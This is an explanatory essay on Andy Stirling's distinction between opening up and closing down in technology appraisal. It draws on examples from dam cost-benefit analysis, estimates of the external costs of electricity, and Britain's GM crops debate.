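# Opening up and closing down in technology appraisal: risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

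## What technology appraisal is and how this debate began

Technology appraisal means gathering knowledge about a technology to inform decisions about it. Toxicologists do it when they test a pesticide, economists when they compare power stations, and citizens when a government asks them what they think of a new crop. Governments have organised such work since the 1960s, usually calling it technology assessment, and the US Congress had an office for it from 1972 to 1995.

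People in the field have long argued about which experts to ask, how to count the harms, and whether the public should take part. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex in England, also drew attention to how appraisers present their findings. They can give the decision-maker one recommendation, which Stirling calls closing down, or set out several defensible answers with the assumptions that lead to each, which he calls opening up. He thinks official advisers close down far more often than the evidence allows.

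### Appraisal and commitment

In England, for example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) examines new medical treatments, judges whether their benefits justify their cost, and publishes its recommendations as "technology appraisal" guidance. Once NICE recommends a treatment as an option, the law normally requires the National Health Service (NHS) to make it available within three months, according to NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?* NICE has recommended tirzepatide, an injection for weight loss. Under its *Tirzepatide for managing overweight and obesity*, the NHS in England must fund the drug for adults when it is the most suitable treatment.

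Most of those adults will wait much longer than three months. NHS England, which runs the service, proposed phasing the drug in over 12 years. Local health boards would get 180 days to prepare instead of the usual 90, and the number of eligible patients would grow in stages to about 220,000 over the next three years. NICE agreed that the NHS had grounds for a slower start and amended parts of the plan, according to NICE's *Implementation*.

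When NICE finds that a drug is worth its price, that finding is part of appraisal. Commitment is the decision or investment that follows, such as paying for the drug for particular patients and at a particular speed. The argument of *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (Stirling, 2008) is based on this distinction. *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) uses it too, and defines appraisal very broadly, as any social process that produces knowledge to inform a decision. This includes farmers' records of their own harvests and a campaign group's report.

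Advisers can tell a minister that the evidence leaves two courses reasonable, and the minister can still choose one and answer for the choice. This separation between advising and deciding is easy to lose sight of because the minister must either license a product or refuse it, and a single decision seems to call for a single piece of advice.

### Expert analysis and public deliberation

Most official appraisal relies on experts. In a risk assessment, specialists estimate what harm a technology could do and how likely that harm is. In a cost-benefit analysis they put a money value on the gains as well as the harms, and compare the totals. Both methods need the same two ingredients. An outcome is something that might happen, good or bad. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is. The value of an outcome multiplied by its probability gives its expected value.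 Suppose a flood barrier has one chance in a hundred of failing in any year, and a failure would do £200 million of damage. The expected loss is then:

0.01 × £200 million = £2 million a year

Where several things could go wrong, the analyst does the same calculation for each and adds up the results. The analyst then compares the total with the cost of prevention. If engineers can remove the danger for £1 million a year, the repair is worthwhile; if it costs £3 million a year, the money would do more good elsewhere. The expected loss of £2 million is an average, since in any given year the damage is either nothing or £200 million. A one-in-ten chance of losing £20 million has the same expected value, although the people living behind the barrier might not regard the two dangers as equal.

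The calculation works only if someone can list the outcomes, value them and find a probability for each. Stirling distinguishes four conditions of incomplete knowledge (risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance) by how far anyone can do these things.

Valuing outcomes was difficult from early on. Stirling and colleagues trace cost-benefit analysis to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that developed it in the 1930s to judge large dams. Analysts could easily count direct financial costs and benefits, but they had much more trouble with a family's livelihood that had no market price, and they often left such losses out.

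The other family of methods brings in non-specialists. In a consensus conference, the organisers recruit about a dozen citizens, give them briefing papers and several days to question experts, and ask them to write a joint report. Citizens' panels work in a similar way, though their size and length vary, and some organisers want a discussion more than a conclusion.

*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) sorts the reasons people support such exercises into three kinds. People with normative reasons think the process should be open and accountable whatever its outcome. Those with substantive reasons think wider participation leads to better choices about technology. An agency or company with an instrumental reason has already settled on an end, such as public acceptance of its product, and wants engagement as a means to it.

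Stirling thinks the two families share a weakness, even though one relies on calculation and the other on democracy. Whoever sponsors a citizens' panel can pick the question, the options and the participants, and so steer the result as effectively as an economist can by choosing what goes into a model. He and others call these prior choices framing. If he is right, replacing the economists with citizens does not by itself make an appraisal harder to steer.

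### Energy and GM crops

Stirling's ideas grew out of two disputes that ran through the 1990s. The older one was about electricity. Analysts had tried for years to settle arguments over nuclear power and its rivals by calculating how much each source damages health and the environment. Stirling and colleagues regard this as arguably the most mature field of quantitative appraisal. By 1997 Stirling was pointing out that individual studies in the field often looked precise but gave widely different answers from one another.

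The second dispute concerned genetically modified (GM) crops, most of which scientists had altered to resist pests or to survive a particular weedkiller. In 1998 English Nature, the British government's adviser on wildlife, warned ministers that the weedkiller-resistant crops might affect biodiversity, and ministers agreed to trials on working farms. From October that year the European Union approved no new GM products. As UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) explains, several member states had made clear that they would oppose any approval until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing. The quarrel was only partly about how likely harm was, because people could mean different things by harm, such as damage to health, the loss of rural livelihoods or corporate control of seed. In 1999, with money from the food company Unilever, Stirling and colleagues interviewed leading science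 advisers about GM crops using multicriteria mapping, a method that records how each person ranks the options.

A few years later the British government tried almost every kind of appraisal at once. It set up a science review under its chief scientific adviser, David King, asked the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit to study costs and benefits, and paid for a national public debate under an independent board. The 26 members of the science panel judged the risk to human health from existing GM foods to be very low, but said they had too little information to predict how the new weedkiller regimes would affect wildlife in the long term. They advised regulators to assess each crop separately. The Strategy Unit expected only limited gains for farmers at first and thought larger ones possible later. More than 37,000 people gave their views in the public debate in the summer of 2003, and the organisers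 reported general unease, little support for early planting and widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies.

Each exercise had its critics. Environmental and organic groups questioned the science panel's conclusions. A House of Commons committee called the public debate an opportunity missed, because it had engaged few people beyond those who already held views on GM.

On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, summarised the three sets of findings for Parliament and announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape from the farm trials. It would agree in principle to one GM maize, on two conditions. The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, asked what the debate had been for if 90 per cent of the public had come out against GM crops and the government was going ahead regardless. The 90 per cent figure covered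 only people who had chosen to take part. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, Beckett replied that the debate was meant to explore the range of public concerns and had never been intended as a referendum.

The maize was never grown commercially in Britain. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reports that Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow it, dropped its plans on 31 March and said that the government's constraints had made the crop uneconomic. Bayer's decision undid the commitment that ministers had made on the basis of the appraisals.

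### Stirling's background and position

Stirling was a member of the science panel, so he took part in this history as well as analysing it. He had started out as a campaigner. *Professor Andrew Stirling*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) in Cambridge, lists him as co-ordinator of Greenpeace International's nuclear, disarmament and energy campaigns and as a member of its board of directors in the 1990s. *Challenging Power, Constructing Boundaries, and Confronting Anxieties* (Kattirtzi and Stirling, 2018), an interview with Stirling, reports that he worked for Greenpeace until 1990. He then moved to the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex because he admired its critical studies of nuclear economics and thought them more effective than those Greenpeace was commissioning. When asked about his politics, he answered "challenging power".

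He has also spent years on official advisory bodies. ISSS's *Andy Stirling*, a conference biography, lists the UK's statutory Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances and the environment ministry's Science Advisory Council, along with European Union groups on energy and on science and governance. Friends of the Earth's *Deplorable Attack on GM Critic* (2003) describes him as one of two scientists whom environmental groups and GM critics had nominated to the GM panel.

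In the Open University's *GM:Science review panel*, Stirling recalls learning, while serving on the panel, that a senior figure in GM regulation had tried to get him removed from another advisory body on the grounds that he was taking a critical line. He told King, who put the matter in the minutes. In the passage that Friends of the Earth reproduced, King "deplored" the behaviour if it had happened as Stirling described, and the panel agreed.

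Greenpeace opposed any release of GM crops, so a sceptic could suspect that the call for more open advice is a way to prolong a losing objection. But readers do not have to trust Stirling to assess much of his evidence, because anyone can compare the published energy studies. His rule also applies to campaigners, since flatly declaring GM crops dangerous closes down the question as much as declaring them safe. He does admit to being selective about what he challenges. In the interview with Kattirtzi, he says he leaves climate change alone because he worries about the wider effects, and adds that maybe he shouldn't. He also has a professional stake in the remedy, because he directs a university enterprise that develops multicriteria mapping.

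Stirling introduced the contrast between opening up and closing down in *Opening up or closing down?* (2005), a chapter in the book *Science and Citizens*, and faulted both analysts and advocates of participation for neglecting it. In a 2007 working paper, he and six co-authors at the STEPS Centre, a Sussex research group on sustainability and poverty, applied the contrast to cases such as Indian dams and African vaccination campaigns. They also added a second concern, the range of options and viewpoints that appraisers consider at the start. A 2008 article in the journal *Science, Technology, and Human Values* presented the argument to academic readers and linked it to the separation of appraisal from commitment.

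The fourth text, "Keep it complex", is the shortest and most direct. In this comment, published in *Nature* in December 2010, Stirling told working scientists that presenting advice as one definitive interpretation was "misguided". In his experience, such advice is the easiest kind for politicians to manipulate. He wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out the reasonable interpretations and what each one depends on. He thinks calculation works well enough for airline safety statistics or the epidemiology of familiar diseases, and he did not ask advisers to give it up. He thought ministers could still act on plural and conditional advice, though he conceded that it would not remove the influence of power.

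Official practice often does the opposite. Committees spend hours negotiating a text that every member can sign, and Stirling recalls civil servants telling him that plural results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. Their worry was reasonable, since Beckett had to approve or reject the maize on a particular day. This raises the question of what an appraisal should give decision-makers.

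## How framing shapes the answer an appraisal gives

How firm an answer a minister can expect from an appraisal depends partly on how far the evidence alone can settle the question. Two competent teams can study the same dam, make no mistakes, and reach opposite conclusions because they set up the question differently. Framing covers every choice made before anyone computes a result, including the question, options, boundaries, criteria and methods. Stirling and colleagues also include people's prior assumptions about what matters most.

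Framing differs from both error and bias. An analyst who misplaces a decimal point has made an error, and will admit it once a colleague points it out. Counting lost fish only as far as the national border is a framing choice. The analyst may understand the objection and still keep the border, because the government paying for the study answers to its own citizens. Bias is a lean towards a particular result. A company can bias a study by picking a convenient framing, but an honest analyst also has to draw the boundary somewhere.

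Psychologists use "framing effect" more narrowly, to mean that people tend to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An operation sounds better with a 90 per cent chance of survival than with a 10 per cent chance of death. In appraisal, framing changes the content as well as the wording. A study of one country will report different fish losses from a study of the whole river.

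### The kinds of framing choice

Stirling and colleagues list 36 factors that influence framing. They think 12 matter equally for every method, 12 matter more for expert analysis and 12 matter more for public participation.

Every appraisal needs someone to define the problem and pick the options. In Kutch, a dry district of western India, officials blamed water shortages on dwindling rainfall and looked to the Sardar Sarovar Project, a huge dam scheme, for relief. Rainfall records for the 60 years before 1997 were erratic but showed no decline. Stirling and colleagues, drawing on research by their co-author Lyla Mehta, attribute the shortage largely to misuse of water and bad management, and say that only 2 per cent of Kutch stood to benefit from the dam. Bringing in river water is the obvious remedy for a lack of rain, but if the problem is overuse by large farms, the options should also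 include limits on pumping and better storage of rainwater. An appraisal that compares the dam only with doing nothing leaves these options out.

Expert analysts also choose a baseline against which to measure change. A new gas plant looks clean compared with an old coal plant but dirty compared with a wind farm. Analysts choose metrics too. If they count deaths, a child's death and an 80-year-old's count equally, but if they count years of life lost, the child's death counts far more.

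Discounting is the expert choice with the largest arithmetical effect. Analysts give less weight to money the later it arrives, partly because money invested today can grow. The present value of an amount V that arrives in t years, at a yearly discount rate r, is:

present value = V ÷ (1 + r)^t

Damage of £100 million in 50 years counts as about £61 million today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, £23 million at 3 per cent and less than £1 million at 10 per cent. Interest rates offer some guidance on which rate to use for a company's own money, but much less when the damage consists of deaths among people not yet born.

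Organisers of a citizens' panel decide whether to recruit by lottery or invite volunteers, and Britain's GM debate, which drew on volunteers, showed how much that matters. They also decide how to phrase the question. Asking "How should farmers control weeds?" instead of the yes-or-no question "Should farmers grow GM maize?" lets the panel consider methods that involve no GM crop. A facilitator who presses the panel for a joint statement will probably get one, and whoever writes the report decides how much of the dissent to include.

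### Dams

A made-up dam shows how these choices work in a cost-benefit analysis. The dam costs $1 billion to build and then produces electricity worth $130 million a year for 50 years. It also destroys 20,000 tonnes of wild fish catch a year. In the simplest version of the method, the dam goes ahead if its net present value, the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs, is positive.

| What the analyst counts | Net present value |
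|---|---|
| Construction and electricity only, discounted at 10% | +$289 million |
| The same, plus lost fish at $1 a kilogram | +$91 million |
| The same, but with fish at $2 a kilogram | −$108 million |
| Fish at $1 a kilogram and discounted at 3%, electricity still at 10% | −$226 million |
| Fish at $1 a kilogram, everything discounted at 3% | +$1,830 million |

The dam and the river are the same in every row. Widening the boundary to include the fish shrinks the gain, and doubling the price of fish turns it into a loss. The last two rows show that a low discount rate does not always favour the environment. It counts against the dam when the analyst applies it only to the fish, but it makes the dam look excellent when applied to everything, because most of a dam's financial cost comes at the start and its income comes later.

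Framing has also shaped the answer in real disputes. The Mekong is the world's largest freshwater fishery, and developers have planned 11 dams on the main river in Laos and Cambodia. The Mekong River Commission, a joint body of the lower river's countries, assessed several scenarios for developing the basin. Kubiszewski (2013) recalculated some of them with different discount rates and different values for lost wild fish, future fish farming and wetlands. The net present value ranged from a gain of $33 billion to a loss of $274 billion. These extremes show how far the answer can move, but they are little help in deciding what it should be.

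A later calculation kept the discount rate at 10 per cent. It covered the 11 dams and 30 more on tributaries over 50 years, according to the development charity Oxfam. The result was a net loss of $7.3 billion, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Oxfam attributes the loss mainly to the value of the wild fisheries. Intralawan (2018) also found that costs exceeded benefits at 10 per cent, and forecast heavy losses for Cambodia and Vietnam. Laos would earn revenue from exporting the electricity, so an appraisal limited to Laos could approve dams that an appraisal of the whole basin would reject.

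One of the researchers, the economist David Wood, said the commission had "grossly underestimated" the loss of fisheries. Better data on catches and prices can partly settle whether it made this error. The commission's later work moved closer to his view. Devex's *In the Mekong, questions arise over impact of favoring hydropower* reports that a six-year study by the commission projected economic gains of more than $160 billion by 2040, but with costs far higher than previously believed. Such data cannot settle the question fully, because many families eat their catch instead of selling it. Stirling and colleagues add that analysts who rely on existing market prices tend to value irrigated land above common land, and men's economic activities above women's.

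Even a dam's construction cost depends on the date at which the analyst values it. A feasibility study for the Se San 3 dam in Vietnam put the cost at $217 million. *Review Se San 3 Hydropower Project Feasibility Study* (2000), by Probe International, a group that campaigns against such dams, put it at $510 million by including interest during construction. The higher figure is the relevant one for an analyst who values everything as of the day the dam opens. An analyst who discounts every payment back to the first day of building has already accounted for the construction period, so adding the interest would count it twice.

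### The 63 electricity studies

Stirling's best-known evidence that framing affects appraisal results comes from estimates of the external costs of electricity generation. These are losses that neither the power company nor its customers pay for, such as illness caused by a coal plant's smoke. In *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002) collected results from 63 studies from the 1980s and 1990s that tried to price these losses, and converted them to 1998 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

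| Source | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydro | 16 | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

Electricity from the cheapest new plants of the time cost between 2.5 and 7 cents to generate. Depending on the study, the estimated hidden damage from coal was either negligible or about ten times the cost of the power. Stirling argues that the studies, taken together, can support "almost any ranking order of technologies" because the ranges for different technologies overlap. A minister who prefers coal can cite the lowest figure for coal and the highest for nuclear, both from the professional literature.

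A minister who did that would be comparing different plants in different countries and decades. A fairer test compares sources within single studies, where one team priced them in a similar way. Sundqvist and Soderholm list ten sets of results that cover both coal and wind. In nine, the entire range for wind lies below the entire range for coal, and in the other, from 1982, the two overlap. On this comparison, Stirling's claim is too strong.

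It holds up much better for nuclear power. In a 1988 German study, Hohmeyer put the external costs of nuclear power at 7.2 to 14.9 cents and those of fossil fuels at 2.4 to 6.5. The European Commission's 1999 results for Germany reversed the order, with nuclear at 0.1 to 1.5 cents and coal at 2.4 to 23.7. Much of the difference comes from which costs were counted. For nuclear power, Hohmeyer included the depletion of uranium and public spending on research, which together made up more than 80 per cent of the lower estimate. Without them, that estimate would fall below 1.5 cents, less than the lowest figure for fossil fuels, although a fair comparison would also have to remove any similar costs from the fossil fuel figure. Sundqvist and Soderholm doubt that resource depletion counts as an external cost, but they accept that Hohmeyer was asking a broader question, about the costs and benefits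 of replacing existing power sources with new ones.

The ranking of biomass against coal also changes between studies. One Dutch study put biomass at 8.1 cents and coal at 3.8, while the Commission's Dutch results gave 0.5 to 2.9 cents for biomass and 1.7 to 24.5 for coal.

Talk of "many orders of magnitude" can also mislead when the numbers are small. An estimate of 0.01 cents is more than thirty times one of 0.0003 cents, but no buyer of electricity would care about the difference. Estimates for coal, oil, gas, nuclear, hydro and biomass all differ by several cents, which is enough to matter.

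### Why the estimates differ

Sundqvist (2004), in *What causes the disparity of electricity externality estimates?*, used statistics to look for the causes. Sundqvist and Soderholm report results from what appears to be an earlier version of that analysis, covering more than forty studies. Low estimates were less likely when analysts used the cost of controlling pollution as a stand-in for the damage it does, or divided a national total of damage among power plants. They were more common when analysts traced the emissions of a particular plant to the people and crops they harmed. Studies that included the mining and transport of fuel gave higher figures than those that covered only the power plant, and including carbon dioxide also changed the results significantly.

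Sundqvist found a rough ranking even after adjusting for method, income and how much of the fuel cycle each study covered. Coal and oil had the highest external costs, wind, solar and hydro tended to have the lowest, and biomass had higher costs than the other renewables. Framing changed the estimates greatly, but some rankings were still more likely than others.

Some of the spread has causes other than framing. Smoke harms more people near a city than in a desert, and the older studies assumed dirtier plants. But an earlier thesis, *Electricity externality studies*, found no statistical support for the common view that location explains most of the disparity. With so few studies, it could have missed a real effect of location.

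Comparisons that hold the place fixed are more informative. The California Energy Commission valued the same pollutants in the same districts by two methods. In Ventura County, it valued a pound of nitrogen oxides at $1.08 when it estimated the damage and $10.85 when it used the cost of control. For fine particles on the South Coast, the damage estimate was the higher one, at $31.32 compared with $3.75 for control. *Differences in methodologies used for externality assessment* describes a similar exercise, in which the analyst costed the air emissions of one reference plant using the models and money values of three studies. Damage to human health dominated all the studies, so the results depend heavily on assumptions about how pollution kills people and what a death costs.

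Some of the spread in results due to method comes from poor work that the field could discard. In 1991 one American team valued sulphur dioxide damage at the price of the equipment that removes it from smoke, about $1,500 to $2,000 a ton. Many plants then switched to low-sulphur coal, and between 1992 and 1997 a permit to emit a ton mostly cost $100 to $200. That was about a tenth of the team's figure, though the harm from each ton had not fallen by nine-tenths. Analysts largely abandoned this approach during the 1990s and turned to tracing the damage from each plant.

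The change did not make the estimates converge. ExternE, the European Commission's large project on external costs, put British coal at about 1 cent in 1995 and at 4 to 33 cents in 1999, after adding climate damage and deaths from long-term exposure to polluted air. Average estimates for climate damage alone ranged from 0.55 to 12.48 cents in the later results. Doubts about the science account for part of that range, but the discount rate alone has a large effect. ExternE's middle estimate was 1.73 cents at 3 per cent and 4.32 cents at 1 per cent.

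Nobody has worked out how much of the total spread is due to framing. This is difficult because the 1980s studies differed from the later ones in method, scope and the plants they examined. But comparisons with fixed conditions show that framing alone can change an estimate by a factor of two to ten, enough to reverse the order of two sources with similar costs.

### What common standards can do

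Standards can remove much of the confusion. They can stop analysts from counting the same damage twice, once as a charge against coal for its pollution and again as a credit to wind for avoiding it. They can also require every team to cover the same stages, from mining to waste disposal. Even so, the European Environment Agency's *EN35 External costs of electricity production* put these costs for 25 EU countries in 2003 at between 0.7 and more than 2 per cent of GDP, depending on the assumed cost of each unit of pollution. For 2005, the agency gave an average of 1.8 to 5.9 eurocents per kilowatt-hour. Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon intensity of electricity*, report that researchers still lack a consensus on how to calculate even carbon footprints, which should be easier because they don't require putting a price on a life.

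Stirling and colleagues argue that even open debate could not definitively justify one value or assumption over another. The spread of results cannot prove this, because careless studies would also produce a spread. Their case is strongest in ethical disagreements, such as how much weight to give a death in a later generation, or whether a death in a poor country should count for less because people there can pay less to avoid it. The ExternE team conceded in 1995 that valuing climate damage requires "important normative judgements".

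A government can set one discount rate for all analysts, which makes studies comparable and lets the public see who chose the rate. But if that rate is 3 per cent, every analyst who uses it will report a figure near 1.73 cents for climate damage. Readers will also need the figure at 1 per cent to see how much of the analysts' agreement comes from the shared rate.

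## Opening up and closing down defined

An agency that values climate damage only at the government's discount rate has decided for its minister how much later generations count. If it uses the same model but also reports the damage at a lower rate, and explains that the lower rate gives more weight to people born later, it leaves that decision to the minister.

Stirling's distinction concerns how appraisers deliver their findings at the end of an appraisal. They close down by delivering a single prescriptive recommendation, and open up by delivering several defensible conclusions, each tied to the assumptions that produce it. Advice that opens up is therefore both plural and conditional. If a committee lists its members' opinions without their reasons, its advice is plural but not conditional, and a minister can do little with it except count how many members hold each opinion. A single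 forecast that holds only if fuel prices stay where they are is conditional but not plural.

*Broadening out and opening up technology assessment* (Ely, Van Zwanenberg and Stirling, 2014) describes the typical form of such advice. One option is best under one value judgement, another is best under a different one, and some options do badly under all of them. For example, advisers on weed control might tell a minister that one method is best if cheap food matters most, another is best if farmland birds do, and a third does badly on both. They can reject the third method more confidently than if they had judged it from only one standpoint, which is why Ely and colleagues deny that opening up means "anything goes".

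A single recommendation is accurate when every reasonable set of assumptions leads to the same answer. Stirling objects to single recommendations that advisers reach by leaving out reasonable alternatives.

### Breadth and openness

Broadening out is distinct from opening up. It means widening the inputs to an appraisal, such as the options, issues, methods and perspectives considered. A commission can consult hundreds of people and still issue one recommendation, and a narrow analysis by one economist can present several different answers. Stirling and colleagues therefore treat breadth and openness as two dimensions, which give four combinations.

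| | Closed: one recommendation | Open: several conditional conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow inputs** | A cost-benefit analysis of one dam, reported as "build" or "don't build" | The same analysis, reported at several discount rates and fish prices |
| **Broad inputs** | A citizens' jury on the future of farming in Andhra Pradesh, India, which gave a single verdict | A workshop on clean water in Zimbabwe, which published its unresolved questions along with its findings |

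Indian and British organisations convened the jury in 2001 to consider Vision 2020, the Andhra Pradesh government's plan to make farming more commercial, with GM crops playing a key part. Most of the 19 jurors were women, and most came from dalit or adivasi communities, which are among the poorest in India. They watched films showing several possible futures for farming and questioned 13 witnesses, including state officials and the seed company Monsanto. They rejected Vision 2020, GM crops and contract farming. Government officials, some of the witnesses and the directors of the British organisations said the process was rigged.

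Stirling and colleagues, some of whom had been involved in the dispute, defended the choice of jurors because the official planners had left such farmers out. But they thought the single verdict hid disagreement, and that the organisers should have set out the different lines of argument. They also report that observers disagreed about where the jury belonged on the grid, with some calling it narrow and closed and others broad and open. This was partly because breadth has several components. The organisers had widened the range of options but recruited from a deliberately limited part of society.

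At the Zimbabwe workshop, held in Harare in 2006, the charity Practical Action and British researchers asked whether nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, could help to halve the number of people without clean water by 2015. Scientists, officials and members of two local communities spent a whole day discussing why people lacked clean water. They considered wells, pumps, boiling and water divining as well as nanofilters, and agreed that existing technologies could solve every real problem of water quality. The organisers still published open questions, including under what conditions nanofilters might be worth using. Ely and colleagues admit that the workshop may not have changed any policy.

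Broad appraisals are difficult to finish well, whether they open up or close down. In *Unlocking participation*, Fuchs (2024) quotes a warning from Stirling's 2008 article that opening up a broad exercise creates many complicated elements to manage, while closing one down invites disputes over the point at which it closed. The jury's organisers faced the second problem.

### Experts and citizens can both close a question

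A consensus conference closes down by design, because citizens have to write a joint report. Stirling argues that public engagement aimed at consensus or a settled verdict can thwart real participation as much as a narrow risk assessment can. Levidow (2022) found something similar in participatory assessments of farm biotechnology, where organisers separated scientific issues from policy issues, and biotechnology from its alternatives. This excluded some questions until participants challenged the boundaries. To some extent the exercises helped to hold governments to account for how they regulated the crops, but not for which innovations they chose to pursue. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, review critical studies in which the ideal of consensus concealed unequal power among participants.

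Participation can also open up a question. From 1996 the International HIV/AIDS Alliance and its local partners asked people in developing countries what made them vulnerable to infection. Earlier programmes had mostly given people information in the hope that they would change their behaviour. The facilitators used maps, rankings and group discussions, and compared what different groups told them instead of looking for one community view. According to Stirling and colleagues, several of the resulting projects went well beyond raising awareness.

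Calculation can also either open up or close down an appraisal. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one assumption, runs the model again and checks whether the options' ranking changes. With the same model and data, the analyst can close down the appraisal by publishing only the central result or open it up by publishing the assumptions that reverse the ranking. Rafols and Stirling (2021), in *Designing indicators for opening up evaluation*, apply this idea to the numerical indicators that institutions use to evaluate research. They agree that indicators usually narrow the debate, but argue that evaluators can design and use them to support several perspectives.

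### Reasons for holding an appraisal

According to Stirling and colleagues, the normative, substantive and instrumental reasons that people give for public participation also apply to expert analysis. The normative aim, for example, is a good process. The organiser of a citizens' jury may take this to mean an equal say for everyone affected, while a toxicologist may take it to mean sound evidence and rigorous analysis.

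One appraisal can involve all three kinds of reason. A ministry might review a pesticide because the law requires a fair hearing (normative), because its doctors want to prevent illness (substantive), and because the minister has promised farmers that the product will stay on sale (instrumental). Stirling and colleagues do not condemn instrumental reasons in themselves. They acknowledge that the Andhra Pradesh jury partly advocated farming without GM crops, and think such advocacy has value if the organisers declare their position and consider how it affected the design.

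The instrumental reason connects appraisal most directly to power, by which Stirling means the influence, control or authority that one group has over others. Stirling argues that sponsors can use expert analysis and participation equally well to justify decisions, in a strong or a weak form. In strong justification, the sponsor already favours a particular decision and wants support for it. In weak justification, the sponsor may not mind which option is chosen but needs a respectable basis for the decision. For example, a government looking for a place to bury nuclear waste will anger someone whichever site it chooses. If it has secretly picked a site, it can commission a study with criteria that suit that site. If it has no favourite, it can still use a study or a citizens' jury to deflect much of the blame.

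A single recommendation suits both purposes, because the minister can then claim that the evidence left no choice. If the advice shows that another site ranks higher when transport safety is given more weight, the minister has to explain why it should be given less. The cases of biased framing in both families of method support Stirling's claim that sponsors can steer either one, but showing that the two are equally easy to steer would require comparing many appraisals.

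### Interest rates and GM crops

Stirling cites two British committees as evidence that open advice is practical. The first is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the country's main interest rate. Its members hear about conditions in the real economy as well as the results of formal analysis. The committee then publishes their differing recommendations and the reasons for them. Stirling asks why science advice does not normally work this way.

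One reason may be that the committee has an easier job. Its nine members all choose a number on the same scale, and the government has already set their inflation target, so they can disagree about the economy without having to agree on what policy should aim for. The members of a panel on GM crops may not even agree on what counts as harm. Unlike an advisory panel, the committee also makes the decision itself, by majority vote. It is therefore a poor model for advising ministers, though it is good evidence that a body can publish its disagreements and still decide on schedule.

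The GM science review of 2003 is a closer match. Its panel included employees of Monsanto and Syngenta, a conservationist from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and a researcher from an organic farming centre. It considered 600 scientific papers and 17 topics, according to BioWorld. *The GM Science Review* (Dalton, 2003) lists the questions the panel asked about each topic: what the range of views was, how good the evidence was, whether scientists generally agreed, whether the issue was unique to GM crops, whether the gaps in knowledge were important, and what might be done about them.

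This procedure let the panel reach firm conclusions on some points while leaving others open. The panel reported no verified ill effects from seven years of people and animals eating GM products, and it found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. It did not settle how weedkiller-resistant crops affect wildlife, and pointed to the farm trials then under way. Stirling recalls that someone described the report as "neither a red nor a green light".

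In his view, this openness helped supporters and critics of GM crops work together, because the report could go ahead without anyone having to lose the argument. Other members partly support him. Mark Avery of the RSPB told the Open University that the reports were fair and that the chairman had made sure all sides were heard, although the members had argued a good deal. The report was unanimous, according to The Independent's *The GM plot*.

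But it was unanimous partly because one critic, Carlo Leifert, a professor of organic agriculture, had resigned about a month before publication. He told Times Higher Education (*Science review uncovers GM angst*, 2003) that the process was producing a message that there was "nothing to worry about in GM" and that too many issues were being ignored. His complaint was at least partly about breadth. The panel had used public meetings to help choose its topics, but Howard Dalton, its deputy chair, said it tended to ignore anecdotes, newspaper reports and personal opinions in favour of published, peer-reviewed research. A panel can openly report disagreements within that research and still leave out concerns that nobody has studied.

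Stirling wrote in 2010 that the experiment had not been repeated, perhaps for political reasons.

### Whether open advice delays decisions

Governments must eventually license a crop or refuse it, and critics can reasonably ask what use advice is if it stops short of that decision. Stirling's answer relies on separating appraisal from commitment. Ely and colleagues think a minister who receives plural advice can decide much as before, but must now defend the values behind the choice. Fuchs reads the 2008 article as saying that it is best to open up first and close down later.

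In July 2003, for example, the panel said that its view of the weedkiller-resistant crops depended on evidence still to come from the farm trials. Once the results were published, Beckett could decide crop by crop. A flat yes or no to GM crops in July would have been less useful to her.

The answer is weaker where the appraiser also makes the decision. NICE's recommendations normally bind the NHS, so two conflicting ones would leave hospitals unsure what to pay for. NICE can still publish the assumptions its judgement depends on, but it has to choose one recommendation itself.

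Stirling, who had helped to set standards for toxic substances, also suggests that open advice could save time. He thought committees would often do better to record why experts differed than to negotiate one interpretation. The GM review gives this little support, because agreeing on how to describe a disagreement can also be slow. Panel members were still sending comments four days before publication, according to *GM science review answers few questions*, a press report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. Even members who agreed on the science often differed about how widely it applied.

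### Whether busy ministers can use it

Civil servants told Stirling that plural results from his 1999 mapping study of GM crops would be "absolutely no use". He eventually presented the results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible. By his account, she was very positive and at once saw the value of having different perspectives on a range of policies. He concluded that the obstacle had been some of the people around the minister rather than her own preferences.

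This is Stirling's own account of one meeting about his work. Ministers are often polite to visiting academics, and he does not report that Mowlam decided anything differently as a result. Still, the story is some evidence against the assumption that every minister wants a single answer. Civil servants may prefer one because they have to turn the advice into rules and defend it in correspondence.

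Larger exercises give the civil servants' worry more weight. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development cost about $15 million, ran from 2003 to 2008 and involved some 900 people in 110 countries. It offered governments a set of options instead of one recommendation, and one commentator complained that "if you propose everything, then you don't prioritise anything". Ely and colleagues found it hard to identify any concrete effect on funding, although they say the assessment changed the terms of later debates. A dispute over GM crops led some companies to withdraw. Ely and colleagues fault the assessment for not explaining the reasoning behind the opposing positions, which left its advice on that issue plural but not properly conditional.

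A minister with ten minutes can probably use a one-page summary of which options fail from every perspective, which remain, and what would have to be true for each remaining option to be the best. The civil servants' criticism would be fair for a longer list of possibilities that left out those conditions.

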